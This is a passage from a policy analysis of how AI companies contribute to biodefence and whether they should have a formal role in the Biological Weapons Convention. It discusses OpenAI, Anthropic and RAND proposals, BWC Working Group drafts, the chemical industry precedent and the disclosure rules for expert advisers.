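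The programme is therefore in use, but the launch announcement reports no measured improvement in defences. In May, Buntz considered the GPT-5 protein experiment with Ginkgo Bioworks to be OpenAI's most concrete public laboratory result, but noted that it measured a whole system of robots, software and human helpers more than the model alone. The experiment also did not test biodefence. In its plan, OpenAI promises measurements that can distinguish "promising demonstrations from validated progress", but sets no numerical targets.

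### What other companies offer

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Such a protein can be the starting point for a drug, but a company would still have to show that the drug was safe and worked in patients. Anthropic withheld protein design and other abilities from general users of its most capable model.

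Google DeepMind's best-known contribution is AlphaFold, which scientists around the world use. In March 2020 the company published structures it had used AlphaFold to predict for several little-studied proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19, and later laboratory work confirmed some of them. The first vaccines did not depend on these predictions, because they targeted a different protein whose structure other scientists had determined by experiment.

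Smaller companies do much of the work on outbreak detection. BlueDot's service has been running for years, and its early warning in 2019 is a documented success. However, one success is not enough to estimate how many outbreaks the service misses or how many of its alarms are false.

Software that recognises engineered pathogens has better evidence because the Microsoft study measured how well DNA screening programs worked after their developers had updated them. The study tested the programs only on computers. The only evidence so far for Radical Numerics' model is the startup's own claim.

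Attribution, or working out who made an agent, is less advanced. In 2020, programmers in a public competition, the Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge, tried to match engineered DNA to the laboratory that had designed it. The best entries beat earlier methods by about ten percentage points. But the entries were trained on designs that known laboratories had shared, and a secret programme would not have contributed any. Even a correct match would identify only the DNA's designer, who might have had nothing to do with an attack that used it.

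### Proposals for a larger contribution

American officials and researchers increasingly expect companies to help. Participants in a 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore's Center for Global Security Research saw partnerships with industry as the key feature of the national response (CGSR, 2026). They thought most of the necessary technology now existed, but nobody had yet combined it into a working defence.

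*An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), released in July by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior American policymakers, calls for investment in AI tools for disease surveillance, diagnosis, drug discovery and attribution. It also calls for secure facilities for testing models before release and better monitoring of the places where digital designs become physical material. Another proposal, mainly for developers of biological AI tools, is to mark the sequences these tools generate so that investigators can trace them. This could help with a careless user, but someone who ran an open-weight tool might be able to remove the mark.

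The Commission also asked the government to share information about threats with companies, which need it to design good safeguards, and asked companies to give officials access to their most advanced models so that officials can understand what the models can do. This exchange is sensible because each side has knowledge that the other lacks. The evidence that AI benefits biodefence is weaker. The brief states that models built for biology can analyse surveillance data faster and more cheaply "than any prior method", but cites only two OpenAI announcements for this.

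RAND's strategy is more specific about which attackers each measure would affect. It concerns extreme cases, events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). The report proposes nine measures, which RAND (2026) describes as follows:

- three that restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools
- one that expands checks on products and customers
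- two that detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs
- three that deter attacks, through early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks

Restrictions may stop a person with few resources, but a state can often get round them. RAND therefore hopes to convince such attackers that an attack would achieve little or that investigators would identify them. This approach suits a government with something to lose, but it would probably have had less effect on Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders expected the world to end.

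Companies are essential to the two detection measures. A person might try several AI models and order from several DNA suppliers, leaving each company with a signal that means little on its own. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that RAND wants a central system to combine these signals because no single organisation can see them all. Such a system would have the same problems with privacy and false alarms as reporting individual users, but on a larger scale. RAND also found that several of the nine measures would lose their effectiveness if the United States acted alone.

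Better models will not help much if the data are poor. Harvard's Belfer Center has published proposals for an AI system that would combine hospital, laboratory and wastewater data, and for funding to extend wastewater monitoring to rural areas and to secure vaccine factories. An AI company can supply the software, but the system also needs people to collect samples every week.

### Promises of help under the BWC

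Article VII of the BWC makes the duty to help after an attack depend on a decision by the Security Council. Doctors need to identify the disease and start treatment within days, but the Council might take months to decide, or a veto might block the decision. AI could help a state assemble evidence for its request, but could not overcome a veto.

States have begun working on the missing procedure. GCSP's *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) describes a workshop in May, a practice exercise in Geneva in July, and draft recommendations that the Working Group provisionally adopted in 2026. TASS's *Russia favors adoption of protocol to bioweapons convention* (2023) reports that Russia suggested mobile medical squads to help members respond to any outbreak. These squads would bring doctors and equipment, which software cannot supply.

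A government could meet part of its duty under Article VII by paying an AI company to help the affected country. A company can also act without waiting for the Council, as OpenAI did when it gave CEPI access during the Ebola outbreak.

Shearer and colleagues point out that Article X, on peaceful cooperation, applies at all times, but each state decides for itself what the article covers and what counts as compliance. To improve this, the 2022 Review Conference decided to develop a cooperation mechanism "open to all States Parties". The BWC Working Group's draft report repeats that wording and provides for an advisory group and a trust fund.

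In August 2026 delegates still disagreed on how the text on the advisory group should refer to Article X. CBW Events' *Some progress in clusters* (2026) reports that some wanted it to mention "peaceful uses", while others preferred "purposes not prohibited under the Convention". The choice could matter for AI, because the second phrase more clearly includes protective work by military laboratories. On the session's last day, the facilitators for the trust fund had nothing specific to report and planned to continue consultations until December, according to CBW Events.

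If states agree on the mechanism, it could match a health ministry that needs help with a government or company that can provide it. The government route of Rosalind Biodefense would fit it badly because that route is limited to the United States and selected allies. This limit probably does not breach Article X, which binds governments, not OpenAI, and leaves them wide discretion. But the promise in Article X was to all members, and many of those with the weakest health services are not American allies. A Congolese government laboratory fighting Ebola might have to apply as a developer or rely on what CEPI produces.

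The developers' route is closer to the treaty's promise because applicants may come from any country, although OpenAI alone decides who qualifies. Iranian scientists would probably doubt that it was open to them. At the Working Group's fourth session, two Iranian vaccine institutes and their Cuban counterparts argued that American sanctions obstructed their work, according to the Iranian news outlet YJC (*صدای واحد ایران و کوبا در افشای پیامدهای تحریمهای غیرقانونی آمریکا*). They also described vaccines they had developed together and cooperation with countries such as Senegal and Mali.

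AI companies would do better to limit access according to the risk of each task. Forecasting hospital demand, interpreting wastewater data and planning a vaccination campaign give little help to a weapons programme, so companies could offer tools for these tasks to any BWC member where sanctions law allows. They could require strict vetting for work such as redesigning viral proteins. Countries that do not qualify for such work could still receive the resulting vaccines and test kits if funders made sharing a condition of support.

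### Suspicion, commercial interest and lost staff

Biodefence can look like weapons work to a rival. Studying how a new agent might spread or evade treatment helps a defender prepare, but an attacker would want the same information. Anthropic became suspicious of the chikungunya proposal partly because the applicants planned to work at a military institute. A Russian or Chinese official could apply the same reasoning to an American nuclear weapons laboratory that uses GPT-Rosalind. The laboratory's openness about the project counts in its favour, but does not show what else the laboratory does.

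Governments can reduce this suspicion by including AI-assisted projects in their yearly CBM declarations, publishing results where that is safe and inviting foreign scientists to take part. Excluding gain-of-function research also helps, though a rival state may not trust a US definition of it. Companies could also put more effort into masks, air filters and outbreak forecasting, which are unlikely to be mistaken for weapons.

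The objection about commercial interest is harder to answer. AI companies warn of a danger that their products may increase, then offer other products to reduce it. According to Buntz, OpenAI already had a $200 million pilot project with the Defense Department and deployments at three national laboratories when it launched Rosalind Biodefense. Free access can also create customers who later find it hard to leave. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post article, reported that OpenAI had briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. The company was therefore helping to shape officials' view of a problem for which it sells tools.

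Governments routinely buy vaccines from companies that profit from them, and an AI tool for biodefence can likewise be useful even if its developer has a commercial motive. But regulators require evidence that a vaccine works, and no comparable rule covers AI systems for biodefence. Before buying one, agencies could require independent trials that compare teams using the model with teams working without it. They could also insist on being able to switch suppliers.

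The last objection is that AI cannot replace the people who have lost their jobs. The Jerusalem Post reported that the US administration had closed a White House pandemic office and a health security unit, and broken up parts of two departments responsible for biological threats. The administration reopened the pandemic office after the Ebola outbreak began. A model might save the remaining staff time by summarising reports, but for every warning it produces, someone must still call a hospital, collect samples and decide what to do. More warnings could make matters worse for an office with too few people to check them.

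OpenAI accepts that its tools should strengthen public health institutions and not displace them, but those institutions depend on governments for their budgets. According to Buntz, President Trump asked Congress in April 2026 for $1.2 billion for AI at the Energy Department and a 12.5 per cent cut to the health department. The request would protect the development of vaccines and drugs against biological threats but abolish the programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies.

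## Whether AI companies should have a formal place in the treaty system

AI companies now write rules about biological weapons, look for users who break them and supply tools for biodefence, but no treaty gives them a role. The closest precedent is the chemical industry, which helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and now admits the treaty's inspectors.

### The chemical industry precedent

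Chemical companies had strong reasons to cooperate with the negotiators, who finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. Iraq had made its chemical weapons partly with Western supplies, and in 1989 a German company's work on a Libyan poison gas plant became a public scandal. That year governments and chemical companies met in Canberra, and the industry declared its support for a ban. Industry associations advised negotiators on what inspectors could reasonably check, and several governments tested draft inspection procedures in working plants.

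Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies have duties but no vote. Companies that handle listed chemicals above set amounts must declare this to their country's national authority, which the treaty requires every member state to have. Most plants that make over 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals must also file declarations. The national authority passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit some of the sites at a few days' notice. An annex to the treaty protects confidential information. Industry associations also meet OPCW officials regularly, and company scientists can sit on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board as individuals.

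This worked partly because a chemical plant stays in one place and inspectors can measure and sample what it makes. Companies also had a commercial reason to want their governments to join, since the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. Before the US Senate voted on the treaty in 1997, the American chemical industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost companies as much as $600 million a year in sales.

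Few of these conditions exist for AI and biology. The BWC has no inspectors and no trade penalty for staying out. A model's weights can move between countries in seconds, and there is no measure of biological danger as simple as tonnes of a chemical. AI companies also represent less of their field than chemical companies do, because universities and non-profits build many of the biological AI tools. But AI companies share the chemical industry's fear of public blame, which gives them some reason to accept outside checks.

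The biological industry offers a less encouraging precedent. In the 1990s, the American drug companies' association opposed routine visits under the proposed BWC protocol because it feared they would expose trade secrets. AI companies would have similar worries about their model weights and training methods.

### What companies can do at the BWC now

BWC rules admit several kinds of observer, including UN bodies, other international organisations, and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and research institutes, but have no separate category for companies. The report of the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) lists the European Union, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency among the attendees that December.

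A company's employee can attend Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) meetings as part of a government's delegation or with an NGO. Chairs of past expert meetings have also invited outside specialists as "guests of the meeting". NGOs may make statements, though in an informal session. The *Provisional programme of work* (2025) of the BWC Meeting of States Parties set aside part of one day for that session.

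Side events are probably more useful to a company, because delegates can question its staff about how they test a model. A company usually needs someone else to host the event. States, the UN's disarmament office and NGOs organised all eight side events at the preparatory meeting for the 2022 Review Conference, according to SIPRI.

Companies can also work with specialists outside the treaty meetings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed an international forum on AI and biology in 2023, and its AIxBio Global Forum now brings together AI developers, scientists and policy specialists to work on safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Both forums can develop technical advice faster than BWC delegates can, but neither can bind a government or a company that does not take part.

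### Proposals from outside governments

Delegates at the December 2025 meeting also received INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). INHR, a non-profit based in the United States and Geneva, drew the 20 recommendations from a dialogue that included Chinese, American and Russian experts. They address risks from general-purpose models and biological AI tools, but only risks severe enough to have a global impact.

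INHR wants governments to consult AI and biotechnology companies when they write national rules, but also to require safety tests for the most serious risks. It says governments should be able to test models themselves, using safe substitutes so that nobody has to create a dangerous agent for the test. They should also consider limits on open-weight release, and legal mandates where competition stops companies from adopting good practices voluntarily. Each country would name an agency as its technical contact on AI and biology. For the BWC, INHR suggests a process for giving states expert advice on the risks from AI.

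Fourteen organisations endorsed the text, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, St Petersburg State University, the United Services Institution of India and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It is encouraging that institutions from rival countries agreed on this much. But none was a government or a frontier AI developer. On the most contested questions, such as open weights, the recommendation is only that governments "consider" action.

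INHR cites the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines as a model for codes of conduct. Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, produced the guidelines in 2021 as ten principles for scientists. Their topics include ethics, training, managing research risks and taking care in publishing results. The guidelines are voluntary and predate current AI systems, but an AI laboratory could easily adapt them.

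States have disagreed even over whether to mention the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. The Working Group's October 2025 draft would have had states "welcome" them as one useful model. In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the reference, although an American university had helped to write the guidelines. Iran wanted to "take note" of them, and Russia also disagreed with the American position. China said that an earlier text had used "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge", according to CBW Events. If delegates cannot easily agree to acknowledge voluntary guidelines named after a Chinese city, they are unlikely to agree soon on binding duties for American and Chinese companies.

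### The proposed advisory mechanism

BWC members have no permanent body of scientists to advise them. The International Science Council (2025) points out that they have relied on ad hoc expert panels and occasional papers from national delegations. The Working Group has drafted plans for a scientific and technological advisory mechanism, which could make recommendations but not decide policy. In the October 2025 draft by the BWC Working Group, it has three parts:

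- a Review Group, to which each state party may send one expert, makes a first assessment of the chosen topics
- a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts studies the same topics and writes findings and recommendations
- temporary working groups of up to 15 people examine narrow technical questions and may include outside experts

In February 2024, the InterAcademy Partnership tested a proposed science advisory mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention, with AI as the topic. Thirty-eight people from 32 countries met in Trieste for two days and acted as the mechanism's smaller expert body. The Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) reports that they considered AI-assisted protein design immediately relevant to the treaty and suggested that a temporary group study it. They also wanted a primer to explain to diplomats what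 AI tools can do and what it takes to turn a digital design into a physical product. They thought a real advisory body could consult the AI industry as well as scientists.

The exercise was easier than the real task would be. The participants came by invitation, spoke under a rule that kept their remarks anonymous, and did not try to agree on recommendations. Government-nominated experts might find it harder to disagree with official positions.

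In February 2026, BWC delegates provisionally agreed that states' regular contributions would pay for the Reporting Committee's experts, CBW Events reports. In August they agreed that the Review Group would report to states parties every year and that each Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. Britain had warned that holding five annual reports until a Review Conference would seriously undermine the value of the advice, while Russia had argued that the treaty assigns the review of science to Review Conferences. For AI, Britain was right, because a report on the models of 2027 would be of little use in 2032.

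Delegates have not settled how far the mechanism must work by consensus. In February, many of those who wanted consensus reports accepted that a report could set out the experts' different views, according to CBW Events. This matters for AI because specialists disagree about basic questions, such as how much the need for tacit knowledge hinders novices. A report that explained the disagreement would help governments more than a vague sentence that every expert could accept.

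### How a company scientist could serve

The October 2025 draft would allow company scientists on the Reporting Committee. It says members should come from research institutions, universities, "biological industry companies" and military organisations. A frontier AI developer is not obviously a biological company, but the draft gives most weight to expertise, and a biologist who tests AI models would have plenty of it.

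The scientist would have to be a citizen of a state party, and a state party would have to nominate them. The Review Conference would appoint them after consultations in which other governments could object. They would serve in a personal capacity, not as a representative of their government or employer. In August 2026, delegates agreed on new wording about the committee's composition, so some details may differ in the final text.

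Suppose the committee is considering whether states should restrict open-weight biological models, and one member works for a company that sells access to a closed model. That member may know more about the subject than anyone else on the committee, but a restriction would hurt the employer's competitors. Under the 2025 draft, members must disclose such a conflict of interest, and the chair may ask them to withdraw from the matter. Ideally, the member would explain the technical evidence and answer questions, then leave while the others write the recommendation.

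Delegates were still arguing about the disclosure rule in August. According to an unofficial transcript from the United Nations, Canada said such declarations were routine in science. Russia said they were unnecessary because the government that nominates an expert is responsible for the choice. It also worried that rivals might use groundless accusations to block experts. The Brazilian chair asked what would happen if someone lied, and whether the person or the country should take the blame. Britain suggested that the chair of the relevant body could review the person's membership. India proposed making the declarations voluntary, but Panama thought this could undermine the mechanism.

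Company scientists should have to declare their interests. Even without a penalty, governments could judge the advice better if they knew the adviser owned shares in an AI company. Russia's worry is reasonable, but a clear list of what experts must declare would make a groundless accusation easier to dismiss. Poland's delegate pointed out that the OPCW's advisory board has a similar rule and said they had not seen a state abuse it.

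Another weakness of the draft is that it forbids members to use what they learn for purposes contrary to the BWC but does not expressly forbid commercial use. A company could gain from knowing early which safeguards the committee would recommend, so the rules should cover commercial use too.

A temporary working group might suit company scientists better than the main committee. It would have a narrow subject and a time limit, and its chair could invite industry experts to contribute without making them members. The Reporting Committee could then weigh their evidence against other sources.

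### Four possible roles

Governments could give AI companies roles other than advising. A company could also report incidents, accept regulation and declare its work as chemical plants do, or help pay for the BWC's activities.

| Role | Authority | Independence | Likelihood of consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Can inform decisions but not make them | Adequate if experts disclose their interests and companies do not dominate | Fairly high |
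| Reporter of incidents | None without a body that can act on the reports | Weak if the company alone chooses what to report | Low for direct reports, higher for reports through governments |
| Regulated and declared party | Strong if the law allows outside checks | Strong if inspectors do not rely on the company's own tests | Very low for binding duties, moderate for voluntary declarations |
| Funder | No formal power, but possible influence | Weak | Uncertain |

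A direct reporting channel would need a new mandate for the BWC's secretariat, and governments accused on the basis of a company's data would probably resist it. Under INHR's simpler proposal for national contacts, a developer would inform its own country's agency, which could share the information with others. But that agency might suppress a report about its own government's laboratory. Companies could reduce this problem by telling the advisory mechanism about general patterns of misuse without naming users or countries.

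Regulation would place the most demanding duties on companies. The October 2025 draft offers two ways to start. It proposes a review of the CBM forms, at which a state could suggest a voluntary declaration on advanced AI models and the checks they undergo. It also encourages states to try out verification measures with "the relevant industries". A government could invite foreign experts to watch a developer test a model under controlled conditions, to see whether the experts could confirm a declaration without learning trade secrets or dangerous details. This would resemble the trial inspections in chemical plants, and two willing governments could do it without waiting for the other 187 states in the treaty.

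Funding is the role that needs the most caution. The draft would create a voluntary fund for peaceful cooperation that could accept money from for-profit entities. A company that gave at least 20 per cent of the fund's target could observe the steering group and speak at its meetings. If the target were $10 million, the right to speak would cost $2 million, a trivial sum for a leading AI company.

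The United States objected to money from outside the treaty's membership. Barring such money would exclude companies, but also the European Union, and the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. Delegates could solve this by accepting donations from companies without giving them any right to speak. A company also should not fund the BWC body that it advises.

### The charge of private arms control

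Sofi, a public policy researcher at Virginia Tech, argues that AI companies are building their own arms control system with "no accountability to any institution beyond itself". His example is a job at Anthropic for a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives, who would design tests of what Claude can do and respond when users make dangerous requests. OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar post. Sofi compares these employees to the verification officers of an international body, except that they answer to a chief executive and a board in a competitive market and can be overruled for commercial reasons.

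In a treaty system, different bodies would normally make the rules, investigate possible violations and hear appeals. An AI company can do all three itself, and a scientist who loses access to its models has no independent body to appeal to.

Sofi somewhat overstates the lack of outside control, since the European Union and California can now fine developers. A company that tests its own products is also more like a car maker's safety department than an international inspectorate. But outside authorities check cars too, and no international body can check AI models that way. The OPCW published a report on AI and chemical weapons in March 2026 and wants to work with developers, but it cannot make a company disclose its test results.

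If AI companies had a formal seat in the treaty system, diplomats could come to depend on them for both the facts and the proposed solutions, because the companies have more data about their models than any government. Large developers could recommend tests that only large developers can afford. They could also direct attention to other industries, as the heads of several AI companies did in June 2026 when they asked Congress to regulate DNA suppliers.

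The chemical industry's record suggests this danger is real but manageable. Companies' concerns about trade secrets affected how inspections work, and the United States refuses to let inspectors take samples out of the country for analysis, which weakens verification because an outside laboratory cannot check a disputed result. But companies still have to declare their plants and admit inspectors. Their influence was tolerable because governments made the final decisions and the OPCW had its own staff and laboratories to check what companies said.

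AI companies should therefore have legal duties before they have any privileges at the BWC. Sofi recommends industry-wide rules that require companies to disclose weapons-related tests to an outside expert body. National governments could start requiring this under their own laws, and the BWC could consult company scientists in the meantime. Refusing to hear from the companies would not make them more accountable, because they would still set their own rules and governments would know less about them.

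### Chinese companies and countries without a frontier developer

If the BWC gave an industry seat to the Frontier Model Forum, American companies would have far more influence than Chinese ones, because none of the Forum's founders is Chinese. Chinese developers produce many of the leading open-weight models, so advice on AI without their input would miss a large part of the problem.

The draft's system of national nominations is better in this respect. China and the United States could each nominate a scientist from one of their own AI companies to the Reporting Committee. Other governments might doubt that either scientist was independent. A temporary group could answer some of these doubts by asking both to examine the same evidence and publish any disagreement. China could also nominate someone from a safety organisation such as Concordia AI, which endorsed INHR's recommendations.

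Most BWC states parties have no frontier AI developer, but their scientists use AI models and are subject to the developers' restrictions. A laboratory in a country with frequent Ebola outbreaks, for example, can explain which blocked questions its staff need to ask. The Review Group would give every country one expert, however many AI companies it had. The Reporting Committee would have only 25 members, so at least 164 of the 189 states parties would have nobody on it.

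Regional balance matters a great deal. In August, Niger proposed that the choice of experts should reflect "equitable geographical representation", so that the experts chosen would actually be regionally balanced, rather than balance being only an aim. Many delegations supported this. The United States wanted to leave out the wording on both geography and gender, and was the only delegation not to join a consensus.

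Poorer countries also need help to use the places they get. Thirty-three experts from developing countries attended the August session through a sponsorship programme, but several small delegations usually had only one person available and could not follow all the parallel talks. Paying the Reporting Committee's experts from regular contributions would help. The October 2025 draft has no similar guarantee for the Review Group, though its experts could take part online. States could extend the funding to Review Group members from the poorest countries and send them the companies' technical evidence early enough for them to consult scientists at home.
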